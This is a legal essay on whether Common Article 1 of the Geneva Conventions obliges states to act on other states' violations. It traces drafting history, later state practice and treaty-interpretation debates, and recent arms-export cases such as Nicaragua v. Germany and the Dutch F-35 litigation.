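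The sceptics have better arguments from the rest of the Conventions. Under Article 12 of the Third Convention, a state that hands prisoners of war to another state must monitor how they are treated. The Lieber Institute notes that the negotiators considered joint responsibility for such prisoners but decided to make a single state responsible. The Conventions also provide for a formal enquiry into alleged violations, and Schmitt and Watts report that the 1949 delegates agreed that only the warring states could ask for one.

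Article 12 is compatible with the external duty, since a state can be required to make reasonable efforts without sharing responsibility for the result. The enquiry procedure is harder to reconcile with that duty. If the delegates thought every party had to help stop violations, it is odd that they did not let every party ask for an investigation.

The purpose of the Conventions does not settle the matter either. They have no substantive preambles, because the delegates could not agree whether to list particular prohibitions or mention a divine source for the rules. Hill-Cawthorne finds that the rejected drafts all stated humanitarian aims, which a duty about other states' conduct would serve. Schmitt and Watts answer that the law of war also protects states' military interests and sovereignty. Even if Hill-Cawthorne is right about the purpose, almost any additional duty would protect more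 people, including duties that states have plainly refused to accept.

Schmitt and Watts also rely on the fact that other rules of international law seldom make one state responsible for another's compliance. Hill-Cawthorne replies that Article 31 requires interpreters to consider specific rules that bear on the treaty's terms, and that the rarity of a kind of rule is not itself a rule. That seems correct, but he doesn't identify a specific rule that supports his side. He concludes that the text, context and purpose leave the meaning of "ensure respect" unclear.

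### What the delegates said in 1949

The ICRC proposed the words "ensure respect" at the 1948 Stockholm conference. It explained that states must not only apply the Convention but do everything in their power to see its humanitarian principles "universally applied". Supporters of the external duty take "universally" to mean by other states as well. Kalshoven and Carlo Focarelli, an Italian scholar and author of a sceptical 2010 study of the clause, think the ICRC meant that a state's whole population should observe the rules, even in a civil war.

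At the 1949 diplomatic conference, Italy's delegate asked for a clearer definition of "ensure respect", saying the words were either redundant or introduced a new concept into international law, depending on how one read them. The delegates of Norway, the United States, France and Monaco said the aim was to ensure respect by the population as a whole. The ICRC's delegate then repeated the explanation from Stockholm almost word for word. No other state spoke on the point.

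Robson calls the answer to Italy "resounding" and notes that no state supported the ICRC's broader suggestion. Hill-Cawthorne thinks there were too few remarks to establish a consensus either way, and therefore that the clause never had an agreed restrictive meaning. The Lieber Institute, though critical of the ICRC's reading, suggests that it may be best to treat the drafting record as inconclusive.

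The record still gives the narrow reading some support. Four of the five states that spoke described an internal duty, and none described an external one. Their reading would not have made the words "ensure respect" redundant, because a duty concerning private people goes beyond a duty to control the army. But these were only four delegates at a large conference, and nobody put their reading into the text. The ICRC's statement is even weaker evidence, because the ICRC was not going to be a party to the treaty. Its 2020 Commentary points out that it had made its view clear before the conference, but as the Lieber Institute observes, one could equally say that states made their own narrower view clear and the ICRC failed to persuade them.

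Pictet's Commentaries, written soon afterwards by people who had taken part, offer a little more support for an external duty. Schmitt and Watts read Pictet's phrase "may, and should" as permission, which would reassure governments that a protest was not unlawful interference. But Hill-Cawthorne points out that the volume on the Third Convention omits "may" and that its French version uses "must". The idea of an external duty therefore existed by 1960, but only as the view of Pictet and his colleagues.

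### From Tehran to Protocol I

In 1968, governments met in Tehran for the International Conference on Human Rights. The preamble to the conference's Resolution XXIII stated that governments sometimes overlooked their "responsibility" to secure respect for the Conventions "by other States", including in wars they were not fighting.

The resolution specifies whose respect states should ensure, which the 1949 text does not. But the delegates accepted it without debate, and Kalshoven thought it "so weak as to be almost meaningless". Dormann and Serralvo, who support the external duty and would extend it to international organisations, concede that "responsibility" might mean less than a legal obligation. The resolution probably shows little more than that governments had become comfortable with the idea.

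Five years later the ICRC asked governments how states could strengthen compliance with the Conventions. According to Hill-Cawthorne, West Germany, Belgium, Canada, South Korea, the United States, Israel and Malaysia treated the external duty as binding, and Britain did so less clearly. The replies suggested that Australia, Argentina, Denmark and Yugoslavia rejected either the external duty or any obligation to take collective measures.

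Robson reads the British reply differently, as saying that Common Article 1 did not rule out collective action to secure respect but did not necessarily require it. Hill-Cawthorne himself calls this reply less clear than the others, so it is safer not to count Britain among the duty's supporters in 1973. His list would still include Canada, Israel and the United States, which are now among the duty's most prominent opponents.

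The conference that negotiated Protocol I between 1974 and 1977 drew on these replies. Pakistan proposed a permanent commission to investigate violations, and its delegate said that under Common Article 1 the other parties were "bound to endeavour" to bring a violator back to compliance. Hill-Cawthorne finds no sign that any delegate disagreed. Delegates from Finland, Vietnam, Belgium, the Holy See, Norway and Spain also described proposed enforcement measures as ways of ensuring respect.

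Sceptics can answer that nobody had much reason to contradict Pakistan in a discussion about a commission. Delegates said very little about the opening article itself and copied the 1949 wording into the new treaty. Robin Geiss, a German scholar who accepts the external duty, thinks the drafting history of the Protocols is rather inconclusive and, together with the 1949 record, tends to count against the duty. The conference records are also better evidence of how governments understood the clause by the 1970s than of what they promised in 1949.

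### Votes and statements since then

Most of the evidence for the external duty is later practice, and most of that comes from the UN General Assembly. In November 1997 the Assembly recommended that parties to the Fourth Convention act "in fulfilment of their obligations under article 1" to ensure that Israel respected it. The vote was 139 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly has adopted similar resolutions for decades. In December 2022 it called on all parties to continue to "exert all efforts" to ensure Israel's respect for the Convention, by 141 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

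Focarelli notes that many of these resolutions only call for action "in accordance with article 1", which could be a recommendation. That is a fair reading of the milder texts, but the 1997 resolution refers to "obligations". The Security Council's Resolution 681 of 1990 used the milder wording, and both Canada and the United States voted for it. Schmitt and Watts reply that states often vote for political reasons, and that the State Department's legal adviser rejected the external duty in a 2016 speech. But that speech is poor evidence of what the United States thought it was voting for in 1990, particularly since the United States had accepted the duty in its 1973 reply.

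Hill-Cawthorne also counts abstentions as support, unless the abstaining state has objected elsewhere. He reasons that a government can be taken to agree if it hears others assert a duty that would also bind it and does not object. This reading is generous, because a government may abstain when it has doubts it would rather not explain. He does not need the abstentions, given how many states voted in favour.

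A more serious weakness is that nearly all these resolutions are about Israel. A government might vote for them because of its views on that conflict, without accepting a duty that covers every war. Some evidence of support comes from other contexts. Belgium supported the external duty in a general Security Council debate on humanitarian law in 2019, and Peru invoked it in 2020 in a debate about children in armed conflict. After the 2020 war with Azerbaijan, Armenia forwarded reports to the UN that relied on it. EU governments endorsed it in their guide to arms export rules.

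Some of the other evidence is weaker than supporters claim. In a 1999 resolution, a committee of NATO's Parliamentary Assembly reminded states of their obligation to "ensure respect" for the Conventions. Schmitt and Watts point out that nobody denies that obligation, and that the resolution did not specify whose respect it meant. The same caution applies to a January 2022 statement in which the five Nordic countries recalled a "joint obligation" under Common Article 1. Hill-Cawthorne takes it as support for a duty about other states' conduct, because the countries were asking the Security Council to monitor other states' wars. He is probably right, and if so, Norway has changed its position since 1949 and Denmark since 1973.

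The clearest opposition came while the International Law Commission was working on the protection of the environment in war. The Commission's draft commentary mentioned that some interpret Common Article 1 as requiring states to use their influence to stop violations. Switzerland and Palestine supported that interpretation, and Canada, Israel, Britain and the United States rejected it. The table compares the opponents' statements with their other conduct, drawing mainly on Hill-Cawthorne's record of that conduct.

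| State | Against the external duty | In favour of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Speeches by government lawyers in 2016 and 2019; comments to the Commission | 1973 reply; vote for Resolution 681 |
| Canada | Argument in a court case decided in 2017; statement at the General Assembly in 2022 | 1973 reply; vote for Resolution 681 |
| Israel | Security Council debate in 1999; comments to the Commission | 1973 reply |
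| Britain | Comments to the Commission | Frequent votes for General Assembly resolutions that invoke Common Article 1 |
| Australia | 1973 reply; doubts expressed by a government lawyer in 2016; many abstentions | Votes for some earlier General Assembly resolutions |

Australia's position is hard to classify. Writing in the ILA Reporter in 2016, John Reid, who headed the international law office in the Attorney-General's Department, accepted that states must not assist in violations and even wrote that they should do everything in their power to ensure respect. But he thought a duty to correct a military partner was impracticable where the partner interpreted the law differently, and he found no state practice to support a duty regarding armed groups. These objections concern the scope of the positive duty and do not amount to a denial that any such duty exists.

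Britain's conduct is even less consistent. At the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in December 2019, it opposed adding the words "ensuring respect" to a text on humanitarian law. Robson explains that Britain did not want the text cited later as evidence that it had accepted a wider duty. Yet in 2021 it voted for a General Assembly resolution that called on states to ensure Israel's respect under Common Article 1, and expressed no reservation about that wording. Given its earlier caution, Britain almost certainly knew that this vote could be cited as evidence of the same kind.

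### Whether practice counts when some parties object

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Suppose ten states sign a treaty protecting "fish", and nine of them begin to treat shellfish as protected. This practice establishes the parties' agreement if the tenth state goes along with it, but not if that state keeps harvesting oysters and insists that the treaty allows it.

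On this strict view, American, Canadian, Israeli and British objections prevent any of the supporting practice on Common Article 1 from counting under Article 31. Schmitt and Watts conclude that the sceptical statements show there is no agreement on an external duty. The International Court of Justice was similarly strict in a 2014 whaling case, holding that International Whaling Commission resolutions that Japan had not supported could not establish the parties' agreement on how to interpret the whaling convention.

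States disagreed about the duty before the recent objections, which undermines any argument that they had agreed on it by then. Australia and three other states expressed doubts in 1973, and Israel, which had accepted the duty that year, spoke against it in 1999.

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions treat practice that falls short of full agreement as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. It carries less weight than practice under Article 31, and it can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it unclear. In the fishing example, if "fish" was ambiguous, a judge could consider what the nine states did, but could not treat it as the agreement of all ten.

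Marten Zwanenburg applies this approach to Common Article 1 in a 2021 article. He finds that the other methods do not give an unequivocal answer, so he considers state practice under Article 32 and concludes that, on balance, it is sufficient to establish an external duty. His approach has the advantage of accepting the usual rule about agreement while still letting an interpreter consider what most states have done.

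Hill-Cawthorne objects that this approach gives practice less weight in theory but then treats it as decisive. The Commission never explained how much less weight practice should have. If one state's objection is a good reason to exclude the practice under Article 31, he does not see why that practice should become decisive under Article 32.

**Hill-Cawthorne's alternative** is to read "the agreement of the parties" less strictly when many states have joined a treaty. Widespread practice would count under Article 31 despite a few objections, and its weight would depend on how many states supported it and how well it fitted the text and purpose. He argues that courts already do this:

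- In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether a state could accept its jurisdiction only for certain territory. Turkey had done so, but the Court ruled against it, partly because nearly all the other parties had accepted jurisdiction without such limits.
- In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on the practice of most states in its region when it held that the right to life did not require a ban on in vitro fertilisation. Costa Rica, the losing state, was reportedly the only country in the world with an absolute ban.
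- In the Wall opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted the UN Charter's rules on the General Assembly's powers in light of practice that included resolutions with several votes against them.

These cases show that courts do not always follow the strict rule. They are less helpful for a treaty like the Geneva Conventions, because the first two come from courts that supervise human rights treaties and may feel freer to develop them, and the third concerned the working rules of an organisation. In the whaling case, an ordinary dispute between states, the court applied the strict rule. Hill-Cawthorne would also count practice under Article 31 when only two parties agree, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "the agreement of the parties".

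His argument about consent is stronger. Critics say that a majority should not be able to impose an obligation on a state that never accepted it. He answers that interpreting a treaty means finding the parties' common intention, judged objectively, and that no party can decide the meaning alone. If the United States can defeat an interpretation by objecting, its private understanding of the clause prevails over the other parties' understanding.

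The strength of the objection from consent depends on what the clause meant in 1949. If the parties had clearly agreed on an internal duty only, a majority that now reads in an external duty is amending the treaty, and a dissenting state can reasonably refuse to be bound. But if the words were open to both readings, each state signed a text that might turn out to include the external duty. Later practice then helps to choose between the two readings, which imposes much less on the minority than an amendment would. The 1949 record gives some support to the internal reading but does not show that the parties agreed on it, and this weakens the objection.

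Zwanenburg's approach is safer because it does not require a new reading of Article 31. Its drawback is that Article 32 gives later practice the same status as the drafting record, so the votes of the past 50 years have to be weighed directly against the remarks of Norway, the United States, France and Monaco. The comparison still favours the external duty. Four short remarks are weak evidence compared with decades of resolutions supported by well over a hundred states, even if those votes are heavily discounted for political motives, and at least one of the four states has probably changed its position.

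### The sceptics' other arguments

Kalshoven believed that states have a right, and perhaps a moral duty, to call on one another to obey the Conventions, but no legal duty to do so. He had asked several government legal advisers whether Common Article 1 obliged their governments to ensure respect by other states, and all of them said no. Private answers from advisers he did not name cannot outweigh public votes by their governments. But they suggest that the diplomats who vote for resolutions and the lawyers who advise ministries may understand the duty differently, which is a reason to treat the votes with some caution.

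Schmitt and Watts argue largely from what states fail to do. Almost any government could publicly condemn a violation, yet most said little about violations in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. In 2015 the United States accused Russia of serious violations in Ukraine and still imported over $16 billion of Russian goods. If the external duty existed, they argue, most states would be breaking it most of the time, yet nobody accuses them of it.

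Hill-Cawthorne replies that governments frequently condemn violations, and that they have many political reasons not to criticise one another for staying silent. The absence of such criticism is indeed weak evidence. The trade figures also prove little, since a duty to make reasonable efforts does not automatically require an embargo. But states rarely accuse one another of breaching the duty, and that does count against it. Victims and their allies usually invoke a well-established rule against those who ignore it, and a belligerent whose soldiers were being shot in captivity would have strong reason to do so.

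Robson argues that when a state owes a duty to all other states, it does not follow that those states must make it comply. If a group of friends each promise to give money to charity and one backs out, the others may remind him, but they are not obliged to. She is right about this, and Hill-Cawthorne agrees that the inference does not establish a duty concerning other states' conduct. But the analogy assumes that each friend promised only to make his own donation. If each had also promised to "ensure" that the donations were made, they would have to work out what that promise required. States are in this position under Common Article 1, because they undertook to "ensure respect" for the Conventions.

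Schmitt and Watts think states would not have taken on such a heavy obligation without stating it expressly. The ICRC replies that each state owes only reasonable efforts, according to its means and influence, and for most states in most wars that is not very much. This makes the duty plausible, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

The external duty is harder to establish as customary law than as treaty law, though supporters sometimes argue from custom to avoid the dispute over the treaty. Schmitt and Watts note that custom requires extensive and virtually uniform practice, including among the states whose interests it specially affects. They count the United States among those states because it fights so often and has so much influence over its partners. States whose territory is being fought over could also be included, and they might well want outside help. Even so, practice is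 not virtually uniform when several major military powers openly object.

The final objection is that stretching the Conventions could damage them. Schmitt and Watts warn that ambitious interpretation may divide states over treaties that all of them have joined. The dispute at the 2019 Red Cross conference gives this some support. Robson describes the negotiations as some of the most fraught of the meeting, and Britain opposed the wording of the basic obligation even though it accepted the obligation itself. The risk of division is a good reason for the ICRC to be candid about disagreement, as it was in 2020, but it has no bearing on what the clause means.

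### Which parts of the duty are best supported

The sceptics accept more of the negative duty than their general position implies. Schmitt and Watts write that states must not encourage violations, though they derive this from the duty to perform treaties in good faith. Robson agrees, including when an armed group commits the violations, and accepts that states must not knowingly assist another state's violations. The disagreement over the negative duty is therefore mostly about its legal source and how much a state must know for its assistance to be a breach.

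The practice on the positive duty mainly supports an obligation to respond to violations that are already happening, because that is what the resolutions about Israel call for. Belgium, Switzerland, the Nordic countries and the EU's guide on arms exports provide some support, though much less, for a duty to prevent violations. Hill-Cawthorne admits that the negotiators of Protocol I do not seem to have considered prevention at all. He suggests inferring one general obligation from the various examples and letting its content depend on the circumstances, but this would extend the obligation beyond what most states have endorsed.

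The case for a legal duty to respond to serious, continuing violations is stronger than the case against it. A duty to prevent violations in every foreseeable war is more doubtful. A government lawyer could still reject both duties in good faith, particularly in a country that has openly objected to them. No court has yet answered the sceptics' arguments in detail.

### The Global Initiative and the Jordan conference

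States could end much of this argument by agreeing on what Common Article 1 means, and they have recently had an unusual opportunity to do so. In 2024 Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa joined the ICRC in launching the Global IHL Initiative, which aims to make compliance with humanitarian law ("IHL") a political priority. Its *Humanity in war* website listed 118 member states in mid-August 2026, including Australia. By November there were 127, according to Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*.

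Member states and the ICRC run seven working groups, on subjects such as preventing violations, protecting hospitals and naval warfare. EIN Presswire's *Egypt*, a report on a meeting in Cairo, describes their task as finding actions that warring parties, "and States more broadly", can take to strengthen respect for the law. This includes states at peace, but the report does not describe the actions as required.

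The results came out on 3 November 2026 as guidance, which the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) describes as a way to turn political commitment into action. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *160 Staaten wollen Einhaltung des Kriegsrechts verbessern* ("160 states want to improve compliance with the law of war") lists protected zones around vital facilities, safe sea corridors for relief supplies, better checks on information about possible military targets, and rules for soldiers' use of digital devices. Arab News adds guidance on how armed forces should refer to the enemy and to civilians. Most of these measures concern a state's own forces and officials, so they fall under the internal duty. Neither outlet reports any position on whether states must act on violations by others.

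The initiative is unlikely to have tried to settle that question. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the governments that met in Geneva that week, "We don't need stricter rules", and asked for political commitment to the existing ones. The initiative wants as many governments as possible to join, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute that caused so much trouble in 2019.

The next step is a conference of national leaders that King Abdullah II is due to host in Jordan on 7 December 2026. In the *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026), the ICRC and the founding states urged governments to attend at the highest level and called for renewed respect for the rules of war. The announcements present the meeting as a political event and do not mention a plan to interpret Common Article 1.

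If the leaders adopt a declaration, its effect on the external duty will depend on its wording. A promise to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions would add almost nothing, since every state has already made it. If the declaration said that states outside a war have a legal obligation to act on violations, it would be important new practice, but it would not be an agreement of all the parties to the Conventions unless the states outside the initiative also accepted it.

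## Transfers of arms and military AI: the duty in court

Since late 2023, campaign groups, a Palestinian complainant and one government have gone to court over arms exports to Israel. Their cases are the best test so far of how far courts will enforce the external duty. Some judges have agreed that a supplier must look into how its customer will use the weapons, but they have been much less willing to decide that a supplier should have refused a sale.

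### From a vague duty to a licensing test

Common Article 1 does not mention weapons. European officials who approve or refuse arms exports take their criteria mainly from two other texts, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the European Union's binding Common Position of 2008.

The Arms Trade Treaty sets a two-step test, which Judge Sarah Cleveland describes in her account of German export law (*Declaration of Judge Cleveland*). Article 6(3) bans a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. If the ban does not apply, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law, and to refuse the transfer if it finds an "overriding risk" of this.

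Suppose state B, which shelled three hospitals last spring, wants to buy artillery shells from state A. The table shows when A would have to refuse.

| Rule | A must refuse if | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | It knows B would use the shells for war crimes | What counts as knowledge |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | It finds an overriding risk of serious violations | Whether A may weigh the risk against the benefits of the sale |
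| EU Common Position | It finds a clear risk that B might use the shells in serious violations | How likely a "clear" risk has to be |
| Common Article 1, as the ICRC reads it | It expects violations, judging by the facts or past patterns | Whether the article imposes this duty at all |

Governments and campaigners disagree about much of the wording of these tests. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law*, a white paper on an expert seminar held in December 2025, reports that participants accused some states, notably Britain, of defining "knowledge" and "overriding" more permissively than they had when they negotiated the treaty. The law review article *Business as Usual* argues that an emergency order from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can give an exporter the knowledge that triggers Article 6(3). That seems too strong as a general rule, because the Court issues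 such orders before deciding whether anyone broke the law. They are better evidence of a risk under Article 7 than of knowledge.

Even so, a licensing office can answer these questions and a judge can check the answers. One expert at the seminar said the treaty gives the ICRC a firmer basis for talking to governments about arms than Common Article 1 does alone.

Common Article 1 still matters because it covers more than the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States never ratified it. The treaty is also limited to conventional arms and their ammunition and parts, whereas the ICRC applies Common Article 1 to training, money and intelligence as well.

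### Nicaragua v. Germany

Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ on 1 March 2024. It claimed that Germany had breached Article 1 of the Fourth Convention by failing to ensure that Israel complied with it, and by supplying equipment that Israel would use for war crimes. It made similar claims under the Genocide Convention and objected to Germany's suspension of payments to UNRWA. According to Nicaragua, Germany had authorised more than €326 million of military exports to Israel in 2023, over ten times the figure for 2022. Nicaragua asked for provisional measures (emergency orders that apply until the final judgment), including an immediate halt to military aid.

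According to the ICJ's order of 30 April 2024 in *Nicaragua v. Germany*, Germany argued that Common Article 1 does not oblige a state outside a war to withhold all military support from a state that is fighting one. Germany said the article requires a proper risk assessment before each export decision, and that its own licensing system provided this.

According to Cleveland, it was "common ground" between Nicaragua and Germany that Common Article 1 includes positive duties to prevent violations by other states. Germany's acceptance is useful evidence in the argument over whether the external duty is law, because a large arms exporter that accepts the duty while defending itself in court has more to lose than a government voting for a General Assembly resolution. Germany supplied 31 percent of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021–25, according to figures in *Nicaragua v. Germany before the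 ICJ* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Law for Palestine.

On Common Article 1, the Court repeated its formula from the Wall opinion that every party must ensure compliance. It reminded all states of their obligations on transferring arms to warring parties, "in order to avoid the risk" that the recipients would use them to violate the Conventions, and added that these obligations apply to Germany's supplies to Israel. The Court again gave no reasons, and it stressed that the order did not prejudge the rest of the case. Cleveland thought it followed that a supplier must be proactive in finding out about the risk and avoiding it. Under her reading, assessing the risk is not enough, since a state could assess it carefully and then accept it.

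Nicaragua lost its request by fifteen votes to one. The judges relied on the facts about Germany's exports:

- German officials check every licence for a clear risk of genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Conventions.
- The monthly value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024.
- Germany said that 98 percent of the licences it had granted since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment", a category that includes helmets and communications gear, and not for "war weapons".

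The dissenter, Awn Al-Khasawneh, whom Nicaragua had appointed as a judge for this case, pointed to one of the four licences for war weapons, which covered 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. They were for use against an enemy that has no tanks, and he thought the evidence showed that Israeli forces had fired such weapons at homes in Gaza. The ICJ's summary of *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2024) also reports a declaration by Judge Dire Tladi, who voted with the majority but wrote that Germany had a continuing duty of due diligence.

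Tladi's point matters more now because the figures have changed. Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that could be used in Gaza from 8 August to 23 November 2025, then resumed. Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case* cites a *Der Spiegel* report that manufacturers received licences worth €800 million between January and June 2026. The total does not show how much of the equipment Israel could use in Gaza, but the Court can no longer rely on a steady decline.

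In 2024 the Court refused to drop the case, but it has not reached the merits. Germany filed preliminary objections on 21 October 2025, the last possible day, which automatically suspended the main proceedings. The hearings on those objections ended on 10 September 2026 (McIntyre 2026, *Schrödinger’s Breach*), and the Court had not ruled by early December. In *Nicaragua v. Germany*, Talmon (2025) expected the Court to rule on the objections in the first half of 2027 and, if the case survives, to give final judgment in about 2030.

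### The Dutch F-35 parts case

The Netherlands hosts one of three international warehouses for parts of the F-35, an American-designed fighter jet that Israel flies. The United States supplies the parts, and a general Dutch licence from 2016 allowed their export without a separate decision on each shipment. In late 2023 Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued to stop deliveries to Israel.

A district court rejected the claim in December 2023. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague reversed that decision and gave the government seven days to stop the exports, because it found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of humanitarian law. According to Cleveland's account of the judgment, the government had denied that it had to keep reviewing a standing licence, and had weighed the legal tests against political considerations, including relations with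 Israel and the United States. The appeal judges held that the tests were mandatory.

The Supreme Court partly reversed that judgment on 3 October 2025. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) reports that the court found neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the Common Position obliges a state to reassess a licence when new information shows a clear risk. Article 7(7) of the treaty only encourages reassessment. But a government that does reassess a licence, as the Dutch government had, must use the international criteria. The court also held that the appeal judges should not have made the risk assessment themselves. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), the minister had six weeks to redo the assessment and had to apply the clear-risk test, while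 the export ban stayed in force.

The Procurator General, the court's independent legal adviser, had concluded that the state did have to reassess the licence, partly because of Common Article 1. Critics on Verfassungsblog (2025) complain that the judges did not consider the article when interpreting the arms treaties. The omission is regrettable, but reading Common Article 1 into Article 7(7) would probably not have created a duty to reassess, because "encouraged" cannot easily mean "obliged". The better argument is that Common Article 1 imposes a separate duty to keep checking, whatever the Arms Trade Treaty provides.

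PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the government kept the ban after the new assessment. The claimants therefore got most of what they wanted without any ruling on Common Article 1. But the ban had less practical effect than this suggests. According to the Geneva Academy's white paper, the government had read the original ban as covering only direct deliveries, so Dutch parts could still go to Israel through the shared F-35 supply pool run from the United States.

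### Al-Haq in the English courts

The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq began its case against the British government in December 2023. On 2 September 2024 the government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law there, according to 11KBW's *Zac Sammour and Aliya Al-Yassin act in challenge to UK Government export* (2025), a note from the claimant's barristers. But the government exempted F-35 components that it could not identify as destined for Israel. Al-Haq challenged this exemption as a breach of Britain's international obligations.

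The claimants in the Dutch case had to prove the risk, whereas the British government had already found that it existed. The government defended the exports by arguing that Britain could not unilaterally stop supplying the parts without very serious harm to the F-35 programme and to international security.

The High Court refused permission for the claim on 30 June 2025, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2025) records that three judges refused permission to appeal on 12 November. English courts do not normally enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and the judges left it to the government to weigh national security against its own finding about Israel. They held that the question was not one for a court. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by a campaigning legal group, stresses that they did not find the exception compatible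 with humanitarian law. The exports continued, and the courts did not decide whether Britain had breached Common Article 1.

### The German constitutional complaint

In Germany, a Palestinian complainant argued that licences to export arms to Israel violated a duty to protect him under the constitutional right to life. The administrative court in Frankfurt and the higher court in Kassel both held that German export law gave him no right he could enforce in court. He then took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

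That court declined to admit the complaint in February 2026. Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms Trade Litigation before the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The constitution gives the state a general mandate to protect humanitarian law, which can become a specific duty towards particular people. But an individual can normally establish a breach only if the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate, and the duty may be weaker still towards people abroad. The judges found it sufficient that the government had an export control system and had taken specific measures over Gaza. They did not examine what the international rules required for a particular licence, so they did not rule on what Common Article 1 requires.

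The blog's objection is that this makes the restrictions on arms exports essentially procedural, because a state only has to carry out an assessment, whether or not its conclusion is lawful. The objection is persuasive, especially alongside the ICJ case, in which Germany defended itself by pointing to its domestic licensing system. The Constitutional Court was satisfied that the system existed, and neither court has yet reviewed the assessment behind any individual licence.

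The blog counts 26 court cases over European arms transfers, of which applicants have won only five.

### Who may sue

National law determines who can challenge arms exports in national courts. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted that campaign groups can do so, a decision described as a landmark at the Geneva Academy's seminar. The German ruling, however, leaves individuals almost no way to bring such a challenge.

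The ICJ has removed one obstacle to cases between states. When The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar, Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no harm. The ICJ (2022) held that all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may hold another responsible for breaching an obligation owed to all parties. On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It also confirmed that an uninjured state may claim restitution and compensation for the victims, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains.

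If the Geneva Conventions also create obligations owed to all parties, Nicaragua does not need to show that German weapons harmed any Nicaraguan. The Court would probably accept this because the interests at stake are so similar, but it has not yet applied the rule to a claim under Common Article 1.

A state with the right to complain of a breach still needs a court that has jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention lets its parties take disputes to the ICJ, but the Geneva Conventions contain no such clause. Nicaragua therefore bases its Geneva claims on the general declarations in which it and Germany accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Germany's 2008 declaration covers only disputes about later situations or facts. Germany's lawyers argued in September 2026 that the Geneva claims fall outside the Court's jurisdiction. If the Court agrees, it would not hear the claim under Common Article 1, but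 the genocide claims could go ahead.

Many states have made no declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States, the largest arms exporter, withdrew its declaration while Nicaragua's earlier case against it was still under way, so other states can no longer rely on that declaration to sue it over Common Article 1.

### Ruling on a supplier when its customer is absent

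Germany's other main objection is that Israel is not a party to the case. Germany relies on the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a case the ICJ decided in 1954. Italy claimed gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943, arguing that Albania owed it compensation for an unlawful Albanian law. The Court would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy. It declined to rule on the claim because Albania had not consented to the case and Albania's legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter of the decision".

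Samuel Wordsworth, one of Germany's lawyers, told the Court that Nicaragua's case depended on whether Israel's attacks in Gaza were lawful, and so could not proceed without Israel's consent. Judge Julia Sebutinde had accepted this argument in 2024.

Several scholars reject the argument that the court cannot decide Nicaragua's case against Germany without Israel as a party. Trivedi (2024), in *Monetary Gold Principle and the Case of Nicaragua v. Germany*, argues that Germany's obligations are separate from Israel's acts and depend on what Germany knew. The University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* points out that Italy, in the Monetary Gold case, wanted a finding against Albania and compensation from it, whereas Nicaragua seeks no finding against Israel and no compensation from it.

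The difference is real but may not be enough. In the *East Timor* case of 1995, Portugal sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. Portugal asked for nothing from Indonesia either, yet the Court declined to rule because it would first have had to judge Indonesia's conduct. It also held that an obligation owed to the whole world does not by itself give the Court power over an absent state. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Complex Relationship* suggests that *Monetary Gold* may not suit the Genocide Convention because the Convention's obligations are owed to all parties. The Court's holding weakens that argument and would weaken the same argument about the Geneva Conventions.

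The Court should probably consider Nicaragua's claims separately. To find that Germany assisted war crimes, it would first have to find that Israel committed them. To decide whether Germany failed to assess a serious risk before exporting weapons, it can look at what German officials knew and did. That failure could be a breach however Israel used the weapons, just as a shop that sells a gun without a required background check breaks the rules even if the buyer never fires it.

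The Court's judgment against Myanmar supports this approach. The majority knowingly departed from the Bosnian Genocide judgment and held that a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide without a finding that genocide took place, according to N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo* ("ICJ judgment on the duty to prevent genocide drastically changes international law"). The American law professor Tom Dannenbaum told reporters that the Court could now rule on a failure to prevent genocide without deciding whether genocide had occurred.

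The new rule concerns the Genocide Convention, and the Court may or may not extend it to Common Article 1. The reason for it applies equally to both, since a duty to prevent harm is of little use if nobody can assess compliance until the harm is done. The change also affects governments that prefer to wait for a court ruling. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said after the judgment that Britain had never made its own legal determinations before a court ruled. English courts have declined to rule on the F-35 exception, so such a government may not get a ruling for a very long time.

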